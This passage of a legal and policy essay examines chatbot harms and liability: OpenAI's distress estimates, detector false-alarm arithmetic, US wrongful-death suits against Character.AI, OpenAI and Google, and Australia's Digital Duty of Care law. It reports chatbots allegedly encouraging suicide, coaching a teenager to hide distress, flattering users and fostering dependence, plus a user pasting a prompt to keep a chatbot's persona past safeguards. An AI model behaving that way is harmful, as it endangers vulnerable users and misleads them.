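OpenAI has much more data than any hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gave these estimates:

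| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% is a share of users, since OpenAI's own post refers to "users active in a given week". The Decoder reports this correctly, but heise online's *ChatGPT* gives it as a share of conversations. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning and the same number showing signs of strong attachment. The two groups overlap, so they cannot be added together.

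OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made 1.2 million people suicidal, since in any group of 800 million people, many will be in despair and some will say so to a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis. The comparison is weak because they counted patients in one hospital system over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users and messages in a week.

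### Why most alarms would be false

The company knows that such users exist, so lawmakers may want to require it to find them. Suppose a provider builds a detector that flags 90% of users who show signs of suicidal planning (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). For every million users, at a prevalence of 0.15%, a week looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
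|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12%, are correct. The detector is accurate, but people without signs outnumber the others by more than 600 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces most of the flags. If the detector checked single messages instead, only about 4% of flags would be correct, based on OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages.

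With 800 million users, this detector would produce about 9 million flags a week, 8 million of them wrong, and would still miss 120,000 people. If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make 57% of flags correct, so small improvements help a lot. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

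A duty to detect distress can still work if the response matches the strength of the evidence. Asking someone whether they are safe, or mentioning a helpline, does little harm when the flag is wrong. Calling the police, telling a parent or locking the account could do a lot of harm, and with this detector it would be a mistake about seven times out of eight. Those steps need much stronger evidence, such as several signs over a long conversation or a clear statement from the user.

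A law that only told companies to detect distress would probably produce too many false alarms, because a company could be blamed for missing someone in distress but would seldom be held responsible for the people it frightened or exposed. Lawmakers could require providers to publish both missed cases and false alarms, and count the harm from false alarms as part of the burden of the precaution. They would also need to decide who judges which responses are correct. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate its models' replies to users in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

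### The safeguards OpenAI added

In September 2025 OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations to slower models that follow safety guidelines more consistently. By October it had also added reminders to take breaks, expanded access to crisis helplines and retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. If users prefer the retrained model to people, it encourages them to keep up their human relationships. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing, which had not covered it when the company released the flattering update.

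The company estimates that these changes cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% compared with an earlier version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o gave, a smaller improvement but against a different baseline. Both figures describe what the chatbot wrote, judged largely by OpenAI's own standards, and neither shows that users became less distressed or less dependent.

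Risk that builds slowly is harder to catch. OpenAI has developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI limits this work to self-harm and harm to others, so it would not cover Beth's gradual withdrawal from her friends.

Safeguards can themselves upset people. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues studied tried to prevent such a loss by asking the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasting it into one conversation after another.

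Grief of this kind shows that people were attached to the chatbot, but not whether the attachment was good for them. It is a poor argument for keeping a dangerous feature. Still, a provider can foresee this grief, and reasonable care might include warning users, explaining the change and phasing it in. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. These precautions will sometimes conflict with safety. Withdrawing that update gradually, for example, would have left people with the flattering version for longer.

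## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

In the United States, bereaved families are suing chatbot companies for negligence and selling defective products. Most of these claims do not depend on a statute about chatbots, so judges must decide whether rules developed for things like cars and power lines also cover a program that writes replies. The first important ruling concerned a companion app.

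### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters supplied by the company or invented by users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises Garcia's allegations. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Daenerys, the character he wrote to most intimately, professed love for him and asked him to stay faithful, and some conversations with other characters were sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He left the school basketball team, spent more time alone and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without Daenerys. A therapist who did not know about the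 app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

His parents took away his phone on 23 February. Five days later he found it and told Daenerys that he would come home to her. When he asked what would happen if he came home right now, the chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards.

That exchange does not mention suicide, so a filter that looked for dangerous words would probably have missed it. Its meaning depended on months of earlier conversation. Garcia alleged that characters had also made remarks about suicide during those months.

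Her case against Google was based on its history with Character.AI's founders. They had developed a chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left to start Character.AI, which later ran on Google's cloud computing service. In August 2024 the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired the founders.

### The ruling of May 2025

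The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before trial. A judge considering such a request must assume that the claimant's allegations are true and decide whether they would support a valid claim. Conway let most of the claims continue, including one that Google had knowingly assisted the startup. She did not decide whether the app had harmed Sewell.

The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. American courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected claims that violent video games were defective because they inspired a killing. But a Florida court had accepted that the Lyft app was a product in a case brought by someone hit by a Lyft driver. The claimant said the app had distracted the driver, and did not object to any idea it expressed.

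Conway drew the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks, no way to report problems and no way for users to exclude indecent content. They also included the characters' human mannerisms, such as saying "Uhm" and displaying the dots that suggest someone is typing.

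The distinction between design and words is less clear for a chatbot than for Lyft. A chatbot's "uhm" is both a design feature and a word, and training a chatbot to be agreeable affects every sentence it produces. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But every chatbot reply depends on some design choice, so her reasoning could turn any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design.

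In January 2026 Google and Character.AI settled with several families without admitting liability, so no jury decided the claims (Fortune, 2026). The ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts need not follow. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like Garcia's may give claimants false hope or may encourage enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry, but the settlements left both predictions untested.

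### Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas

Two later cases concern general-purpose assistants. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents how he felt.

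No finding has been reported in *Raine* on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped it with about a dozen similar cases at the end of January 2026. One judge can now manage the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but each family must still prove what happened to its own relative. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen claims, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

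Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. Jonathan had begun using Google's chatbot, Gemini, for ordinary tasks such as help with writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). His father alleges that over two months, Jonathan named the chatbot Xia, it called him its husband, and it invented real-world missions to obtain a robot body for it, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*. He also alleges that Gemini guided Jonathan towards staging a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026).

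Google says the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play, and that Gemini repeatedly told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026) records that by April Google had not filed a formal answer and the court had scheduled a first planning conference for 2 June.

### Duty: who created the risk

American law does not ordinarily require anyone to prevent another person's suicide, but a hospital that takes a patient into its custody can assume that duty. One of Garcia's two possible arguments was that Character.AI had assumed the same duty through its control over the app. She conceded that the company had no physical control over Sewell, and Conway noted that she had cited no authority for treating control over the app as enough.

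The other argument succeeded. Under Florida law, someone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce that risk if they can control it. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew the dangers, and Conway accepted that releasing the app had created a risk they could control. This reasoning would also cover general-purpose assistants, since it depends on what the provider released and could change, not on whether it sold the product for companionship. California, where the Raines sued, also imposes a general duty of ordinary care, although its judges can make exceptions for policy reasons.

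A duty based on risk can protect people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A California state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case continued (Daily Journal, 2026). If a court recognises a duty to Adams, providers will have to consider the people around a deluded user as well as the user.

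### Breach: what a careful company would have built

American courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. This approach resembles Hand's test, though claimants in strict liability do not have to prove carelessness. The alternatives in Garcia's case were relatively easy to describe, because a company can add an age check or a reporting button without deciding what a character should say about love.

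A safer alternative is harder to specify when the alleged fault is the chatbot's manner. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that Gavalas' family wants a court to make Google add safety features around suicide. If Google can confirm from the logs that Gemini offered hotline numbers, it will have evidence that it took precautions. The family could reply that a careful company would have ended the role-play after the first referral. A system that detects a crisis and then resumes the role-play may be worse than one that never detects it, because the provider had a warning and could have acted on it.

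*Emma v. Google*, filed on 4 November 2026, concerns when a provider should tell someone else that a user is at risk. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), written by the claimant's lawyers, alleges that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. Gemini appeared in the search page on her school computer, though she had not sought out a chatbot, and within months she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. No alert reached her school or parents. Telling a parent after a single automatic alarm would usually be a mistake, but a child's repeated statements over thousands of messages would justify it.

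Companies' own documents may help prove what they could have done. OpenAI admitted that it had not tested its flattering update for sycophancy, but only after Adam Raine had died, so the admission alone cannot show what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT. American courts also restrict the use of later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them. The Raines will therefore need internal messages, test results and Adam's chat logs from before his death.

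### Causation: illness and choice

Many American courts have treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant had custody of the person. Chatbot companies will probably rely on this. The best reply is that self-harm was the danger their safeguards should have addressed. The defense is weak if a company should have foreseen that someone might act on its chatbot's encouragement.

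That reply does not prove that the chatbot made a difference. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 10,000 severely depressed users would need emergency psychiatric care in a given month anyway, and a faulty chatbot raises the number to 16. The chatbot then causes 6 of the 16 emergencies, or 37.5%. A claimant who had only these statistics would lose, because the chatbot probably did not cause any particular emergency. The total would have to exceed 20 for the chatbot to be the probable cause.

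Claimants therefore need evidence about the individual. Chat logs can show what a person intended before a conversation, what the chatbot replied and what the person did next. The order of events may also help. Sewell was diagnosed after he started using Character.AI, and Gavalas had no documented history of mental health problems, The Decoder reports. Neither fact is conclusive, since many people with depression are undiagnosed and Sewell might have started using the app because he was already unhappy.

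A plaintiff's illness does not by itself defeat a claim, because courts generally hold defendants liable for the full injury even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so long as the defendant's breach was a cause of it. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a claim by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Because he survived, he can testify about how he understood the replies, unlike Sewell or Adam. The Vanderbilt records suggest that claims like his will be common, because clinicians there more often thought a chatbot had worsened existing symptoms than caused symptoms in a healthy person.

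When Google describes Gavalas' conversations as role-play, it is partly arguing that he chose their direction. Someone who directs a fantasy seems more responsible for it than someone who asks for help. But Voinea and colleagues argue that people can know a character is fictional and still feel real emotions about it, as readers of novels do. Character.AI's notice that "everything Characters say is made up" would therefore not necessarily protect a user who had read and believed it. A chatbot also adds to the story at every turn, so the user does not control it alone. A jury could still hold an adult user partly responsible and, in many states, reduce the damages accordingly.

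### Damage: why death makes the claim easier

Courts recognise death as damage, and wrongful death statutes let relatives sue for their own losses. This partly explains why the leading chatbot cases concern suicides, even though most users chatbots might harm do not die.

Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law requires outrageous conduct, which usually means offensive physical contact, and all the conduct in this case took place through a screen. The conduct also had to be directed at Garcia herself, or at her son while she was present. A parent whose child survived the same conversations but became frightened and withdrawn would face the same obstacle if she sued for her own distress.

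Beth, who missed a party and stopped seeing a friend, would find it very hard to sue for those losses. Claims about misleading marketing are one way around this problem, because they treat the deception itself as part of the wrong. Conway allowed Garcia's claim that the company had misled users with characters that insisted they were real, but Florida law still required actual damages.

State governments can sue under consumer law without proving what caused a particular person's death. Eight state attorneys general brought such a case against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had filed a similar one in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly allege that the company advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to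 keep them engaged. If these claims succeed, they will address emotional dependence at a scale that families' lawsuits cannot. However, they rely on OpenAI's promises about safety, so a company that made no such promises would be harder to sue this way.

### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American social media companies a defence that chatbot providers probably lack. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts a message that encourages suicide, the victim's family can sue the stranger but usually not the platform that carried the message.

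The protection does not cover information that the company helped to create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". When Gemini generates a reply, the text comes from Google's model rather than from a third party.

A provider could argue that the user's messages shaped the reply, or that the model learned from other people's writing. Both are true, but they are weak defences because a company that is responsible only "in part" for creating something can still lose the protection. The argument is stronger when a chatbot quotes a website exactly. Characters invented by users are an intermediate case. A user may write a character's name and description, but Garcia alleged that the replies depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. Ofcom, applying British law, instead treats what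 such characters generate as user content.

American appeals courts do not have to accept this reading merely because it fits the statute's words, and a provider may still persuade one to extend the protection. In *Garcia*, the defendants relied mainly on other arguments, above all the First Amendment.

### The First Amendment defence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and a court uses government power when it awards damages for speech. AEI, a think tank, quotes Character.AI's argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led a child to suicide. Character.AI also argued that its users had a right to receive the text its characters generated.

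Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything.

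Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett suggested that when a company writes software to remove posts that take a certain position, the software carries out the company's choice about what to express. If the company instead leaves the decision to an AI system, it is less clear that any person has made such a choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

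AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says this is mistaken. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech campaign group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. The critics have the better argument on this point. If chatbot output were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and readers would lose those criticisms whether or not a human had written them.

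But First Amendment rights don't rule out liability, since newspapers have them and can still lose defamation cases. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation claim over false statements generated by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation is a long-established exception to First Amendment protection, with its own safeguards for speakers, so the case does not establish that companies are liable for conversations that are merely unhealthy.

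Claims about a chatbot's design pose less risk to protected speech than claims about its words. A court can fault a company for leaving out an age check without judging whether a character should discuss death, though adults may object to proving their age. Sycophancy is a harder case because rewarding agreement in training is a design choice, but a court could correct it only by influencing what the chatbot tells people. A claim limited to encouraging self-harm would restrict much less protected conversation than a claim against agreement in general.

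### The social media trials

Lawyers suing social media companies were the first to develop the design argument, largely because of Section 230. They blamed features such as endless scrolling and autoplay rather than the posts. Courts disagreed about this argument. Conway cites a 2023 California decision that Facebook was more like a service than a product, and a federal decision from the same year that let product claims proceed over particular features of several platforms.

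In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million to a young woman who said the design of their platforms had addicted her as a child. In the same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law. The state brought that case, so the outcome did not depend on what had injured any one child. The two verdicts show that jurors can hold a company responsible for how it built a feed, but they do not bind other juries.

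Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. In November, a California appeal court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The claimants were public institutions rather than injured children, so the decision restricts who can sue but doesn't reject the design argument for everyone.

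A person suing over a social media feed has to separate the effect of endless scrolling from the effect of the posts, which is difficult because endless scrolling does no harm without posts to scroll through. People suing over a chatbot have less need to separate design from content, because the provider's model also produced the words. Identifying a design fault still helps them show that the chatbot is a product and answer the First Amendment defence. The social media verdicts are therefore useful to them, but a case about Gemini's replies to one man raises questions that the juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico did not have to answer.

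### New Jersey's bill

New Jersey may settle by statute whether chatbots are products. Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would expressly let people bring product liability claims over chatbots and add rules on content and data privacy. A committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Assembly's appropriations committee, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. EPIC, a privacy organisation, helped write the template that supporters say the bill is based on.

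Even under strict liability, a family would have to prove that a defect in the chatbot caused the injury, which is the harder part of most chatbot cases. A state law also cannot override the First Amendment. But the bill would spare families an expensive preliminary argument, which could matter a great deal to those with little money. Australia's proposal for a statutory right to sue is a different approach to the same problem of access to compensation.

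### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Plaintiffs who win can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as saying that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had left it unable to fund the business.

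It filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. The filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with unpaid injury claims normally become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after the company pays secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If $10 million remained for claims worth $100 million, each claimant would receive 10 cents on the dollar. A family with an unpaid settlement would usually be in the same position, unless insurance or another defendant covered the settlement.

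Bot Mutiny reports that the company told the court it had filed to pursue "value-maximizing transactions", which could include selling the platform. Courts often let a buyer take a bankrupt company's assets free of earlier claims, so families might be unable to sue a new owner over past conversations, even if the chatbots kept running. The pause does not ordinarily protect other defendants, so Garcia's theory about Google matters more to anyone who has not settled.

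State attorneys general have tried to influence any sale. On 14 October they told the court that any transfer had to address child safety, age checks and users' data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They reserved the right to object later. Bankruptcy generally does not stop a state from enforcing safety laws, but it limits the state's ability to collect money. The attorneys general can therefore still press for safer chatbots after the company has run out of money to compensate the families.

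## Australia: one duty of care for feeds and chatbots

On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a law that places social media feeds and chatbots under the same duty of care. Britain had split its duty into many specific ones and left out chatbots that only talk to their users, so the Australian law is a more direct test than Britain's of whether a duty designed for feeds can govern chatbot conversations. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, will enforce the law. According to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), the law is also meant to let Australians sue companies over harm from the design and operation of their platforms, something Woods and Perrin's original proposal did not do.

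### From industry codes to a general duty

Australia already regulated some chatbots through industry codes. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies write the codes, the Commissioner registers them, and companies must follow them. Codes that took effect in March 2026 require some chatbot providers, including providers of companion chatbots, to keep children away from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating. A companion chatbot can avoid all of this material and still make a child depend on it.

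A 2024 review of the Act recommended a general duty of care. The Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety* quotes the review's view that such a duty could cope with "technologies and harms not yet dreamed of". The government responded to the review in April 2026. The next month, the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) described its plans. On 8 September the government released an exposure draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), and gave the public two weeks to comment. The communications minister, Anika Wells, introduced the bill on 15 October. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 October, and the government won the Senate votes it needed through a deal with the Greens.

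The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), shows that the bill by then had the same main parts as the draft, with some sections renumbered and others added. The draft is a good guide to how the duty works, but the law is worded differently.

The new regime will replace the industry codes, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). Under the draft, the codes would end on the day the duty began, a year after Royal Assent. The draft would let the Commissioner publish guidelines to "assist" companies, but following them would not protect a company from liability, whereas following Ofcom's codes does in Britain. This gives companies less reason to tick boxes but also makes it harder for them to know when they have done enough.

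### What a safe online environment means

The draft required anyone responsible for an online service to ensure "a safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (Faisal, 2026) describes the final duty as taking appropriate action to provide such an environment. That sounds slightly weaker, because a company can take appropriate action and still fail. In the draft, a safe environment had three parts.

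| Who is protected | From what |
|---|---|
| Everyone in Australia | "Seriously harmful" material and conduct, such as child sexual abuse, death threats, and encouragement of suicide, self-harm, terrorism, crime or illicit drug use |
| Under-18s | Pornography, bullying, encouragement of disordered eating, hostile attitudes towards women, dangerous stunts, anything else that could seriously harm a child, and harm from design features |
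| Under-16s on social media | Design features with "negative behavioural impacts", such as endless feeds |

The list of harms for adults is closed unless the minister adds to it, but the list for children ends with an open category, so a company cannot assume that an unlisted harm to a child is outside the duty.

Parts of the draft suit chatbots better than the British Act does. The draft covered conduct as well as material, so a regulator could consider how a chatbot behaves over an evening as well as what each reply contains. It also covered harm from "any combination" of material and conduct. That would have been useful in the case of Molly Russell, where most of the posts broke no rule individually, and it gives the law a way to deal with relational harm. The draft included harm to people who were not users, so the duty could protect someone like Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after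 long conversations with ChatGPT.

### What companies have to weigh

Under the draft, a company deciding what was reasonably practicable had to consider the likelihood and severity of the harm, what it knew or should have known, and what suitable precautions existed. Only then could it consider the cost, including whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. This approach resembles British workplace safety law and is stricter than Hand's test.

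Unlike Hand's formula, the draft also required companies to weigh a precaution's effect on people's privacy, and whether that effect was grossly disproportionate. This matters more for a chatbot than for a feed, because a provider can often find out that someone is in danger only by analysing what they have confided.

In a service with 2 million Australian users, the hypothetical detector of suicidal planning would flag about 22,700 people a week, of whom only 2,700 would show real signs of such planning. If staff read every flagged conversation, they would read the private thoughts of about 20,000 people without those signs, which a court might well find disproportionate. If the chatbot instead asked flagged users whether they were safe, the burden would be small and no employee would read anything. A company that did neither would have trouble defending itself, since OpenAI has published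 estimates of how many of its users show these signs, and every provider has access to those estimates.

### How chatbots came within the law

Most of the services the draft covered came from the existing Act, including social media, search engines, app stores and hosting services. A separate paragraph added AI services, but only if they let users both generate material with AI and share it through one of the other services.

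This condition makes sense for fake nude images, which do much of their harm when someone passes them on, but little sense for a conversation. The reply that persuaded Beth to skip a party would have affected her just as much if she never showed it to anyone. The meaning of sharing is also unclear. Almost any chatbot lets users copy a reply and paste it into a message, so if copying counts, the condition excludes hardly any chatbots. If only a share button counts, a provider could escape this part of the law by removing it, much as a provider in Britain might escape the search duties by removing web search.

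The draft might have covered some chatbots anyway as "designated internet services", a broad category in the existing Act that includes many websites and apps. But a provider could have disputed that for years, and the separate paragraph on AI would have helped it argue that Parliament meant to exclude private chatbots.

The government removed most of this doubt. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* reports that the government named AI chatbots, among other services, when it introduced the bill in October. Faisal gives the final scope as services that generate material using AI, including chatbots, with no condition about sharing. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* also lists chatbot providers among the companies with duties. This closes the gap that British ministers are still consulting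 on, for both lawful and illegal material.

A law this broad needs a way to exclude harmless services. Wells said that it would not cover low-risk small businesses, and gave the example of a café's website. The draft let the minister exempt services that pose little risk or have few Australian users. A café could presumably add a booking chatbot without having to write a risk assessment about emotional dependence, although the minister would have to set the limit of the exemption somewhere between that and a companion chatbot.

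The draft also imposed the duty on both those who provide a service and those in a position to control it day to day. Many companion apps run on another company's model. The app's provider would clearly owe the duty, but the model's developer would owe it for the app only if it could control the app day to day. Supplying a model under contract might not be enough.

### Is a chatbot a recommender?

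The draft named five design features: recommender features, endless feeds, feedback such as view counts, posts that disappear after a time, and features available only to logged-in users. A service had a recommender feature if it could use information associated with a user's account to select material and show it to that user.

Beth's chatbot meets most of this definition. The provider's software takes a note about her friend Jess from her account, adds it to the model's input, and displays a reply that depends on it. The difficulty is the word "select", because the provider could argue that it generated the material rather than selecting it.

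But some chatbots do select material. In the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the software drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that a reward model scored highest. If Beth's provider did the same and used her notes to choose the reply, it would be selecting material in the ordinary sense. Whether her chatbot was a recommender would then depend on an engineering detail that she cannot see and that makes little difference to her.

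The definition of an endless feed included a feed that has an end but to which the service adds material "in response to the end-user's input". This fairly describes a conversation with a chatbot, if a conversation counts as a feed. A court would probably be reluctant to find that it does, because the drafters were plainly thinking of scrolling.

The draft's list of design features was not exhaustive, so a chatbot's memory, human-sounding voice or unprompted messages could count even if social networks had nothing similar. Providers had to manage all such features "appropriately" and protect children from the harm they caused. The strictest rule, which required companies to switch off certain features for under-16s, applied only to social media services, so a 15-year-old's chatbot could keep them.

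This contrasts oddly with Australia's minimum age for social media, in force since 10 December 2025 (Squire Patton Boggs, *Digital duty of care*). A 15-year-old who may not have an account on the main social networks may still talk to a chatbot at any hour.

According to So, the final law also requires platforms to let users turn off algorithms. On a feed, this could mean showing posts in chronological order. A chatbot cannot reply without its model, so the nearest equivalent would be turning off its memory, which would not stop a single long conversation from going wrong.

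### Private conversations between adults

Under the draft, companies did not have to do anything about lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults". This exemption protects two friends who text each other about their troubles, and it gives a messaging company a reason not to read their messages.

The exception needs an adult on both sides, and a chatbot is not an adult and cannot consent. On an ordinary reading, the exception therefore does not apply to a conversation with a chatbot, even if the user is an adult who consented to everything. For the same reason, it would not cover a group chat that two adults had invited a chatbot to join.

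This is the right result for safety, since the exception would otherwise remove most adult users of companion apps from the duty. However, it raises a privacy concern. If a woman tells a friend that she feels hopeless, the duty does not apply, but if she tells a chatbot, the provider may have to act. Her main protection is then the requirement to weigh privacy, which is weaker than the exception because a company can weigh her privacy and still decide to monitor her.

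### Risk assessments

The draft required every provider to assess in writing "all reasonably foreseeable risks", the content, design features and other systems that caused them, and the people they might affect. The provider also had to record what it was doing about each risk, how well it expected this to work, and why. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and before any change that could introduce new risks, keep each assessment for six years, and give it to the Commissioner within 30 days of a request.

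The requirement to assess changes in advance is especially useful for chatbots, since one update can change how a chatbot treats millions of people. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releasing the April 2025 update that made its chatbot flatter users. Under the draft, it would have had to write down what risks the new training signal could create and why it expected its safeguards to work. This might not have prevented the release, because a company that does not foresee a problem can write a confident assessment. But the Commissioner could later have compared the assessment with what the company's expert testers had said.

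Outside researchers may also find it easier to study chatbots. The November bill had provisions on research access to data and on "sock puppet" identities, which are accounts for invented people. Researchers could use these accounts to see how a chatbot answers a simulated teenager, and the provider's data to see what happens to real teenagers.

### Fines and the right to sue

The draft set the maximum penalty for breaching the duty at 60,000 penalty units. A unit is worth A$364, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers, so the maximum for an individual is A$21.84 million. Courts can fine a company up to five times that, which is the A$109.2 million Telecompaper reported in October.

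Parliament then raised the maximum to 5% of global revenue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). Five per cent exceeds A$109.2 million only if a company's revenue is above about A$2.2 billion, so the change matters most to the largest companies. A company with revenue of A$200 billion could face a fine of A$10 billion. The Commissioner's other powers may be more useful against a small companion app. Under the draft, the Commissioner could direct a company to take specific steps, such as removing messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and could seek a further penalty if it refused.

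The right to sue is a bigger departure from the original plan. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, points out that the earlier framework aimed to prevent harm and gave people no dedicated way to claim compensation for it. She thinks private claims could push large companies to change where fines have not.

Two accounts of this right differ in ways that could decide many chatbot cases. According to So's article, Popa described a right to sue social media companies when the design and operation of their platforms cause harm. Aashish Srivastava, of Monash Business School, described a remedy for people when a platform violates the duty of care. If Srivastava's account is more accurate, the right extends to chatbot providers because they owe the duty, but claimants must also show that the duty covers the kind of harm they suffered. If Popa's account is more accurate, the kind of harm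 matters less, but a chatbot provider may not count as a social media company.

Either way, claimants under the statute would not have to establish that the company owed them a duty, which Megan Garcia had to do in Florida. They would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, objected to private claims before the law passed. In its submission, *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) warn that private claims lead to frivolous lawsuits and that the bill's broad definitions make it hard to comply with. A vague duty is more expensive when thousands of people can sue over it. However, Australian courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak claims more than the American system does.

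### Kate Chaney's amendment

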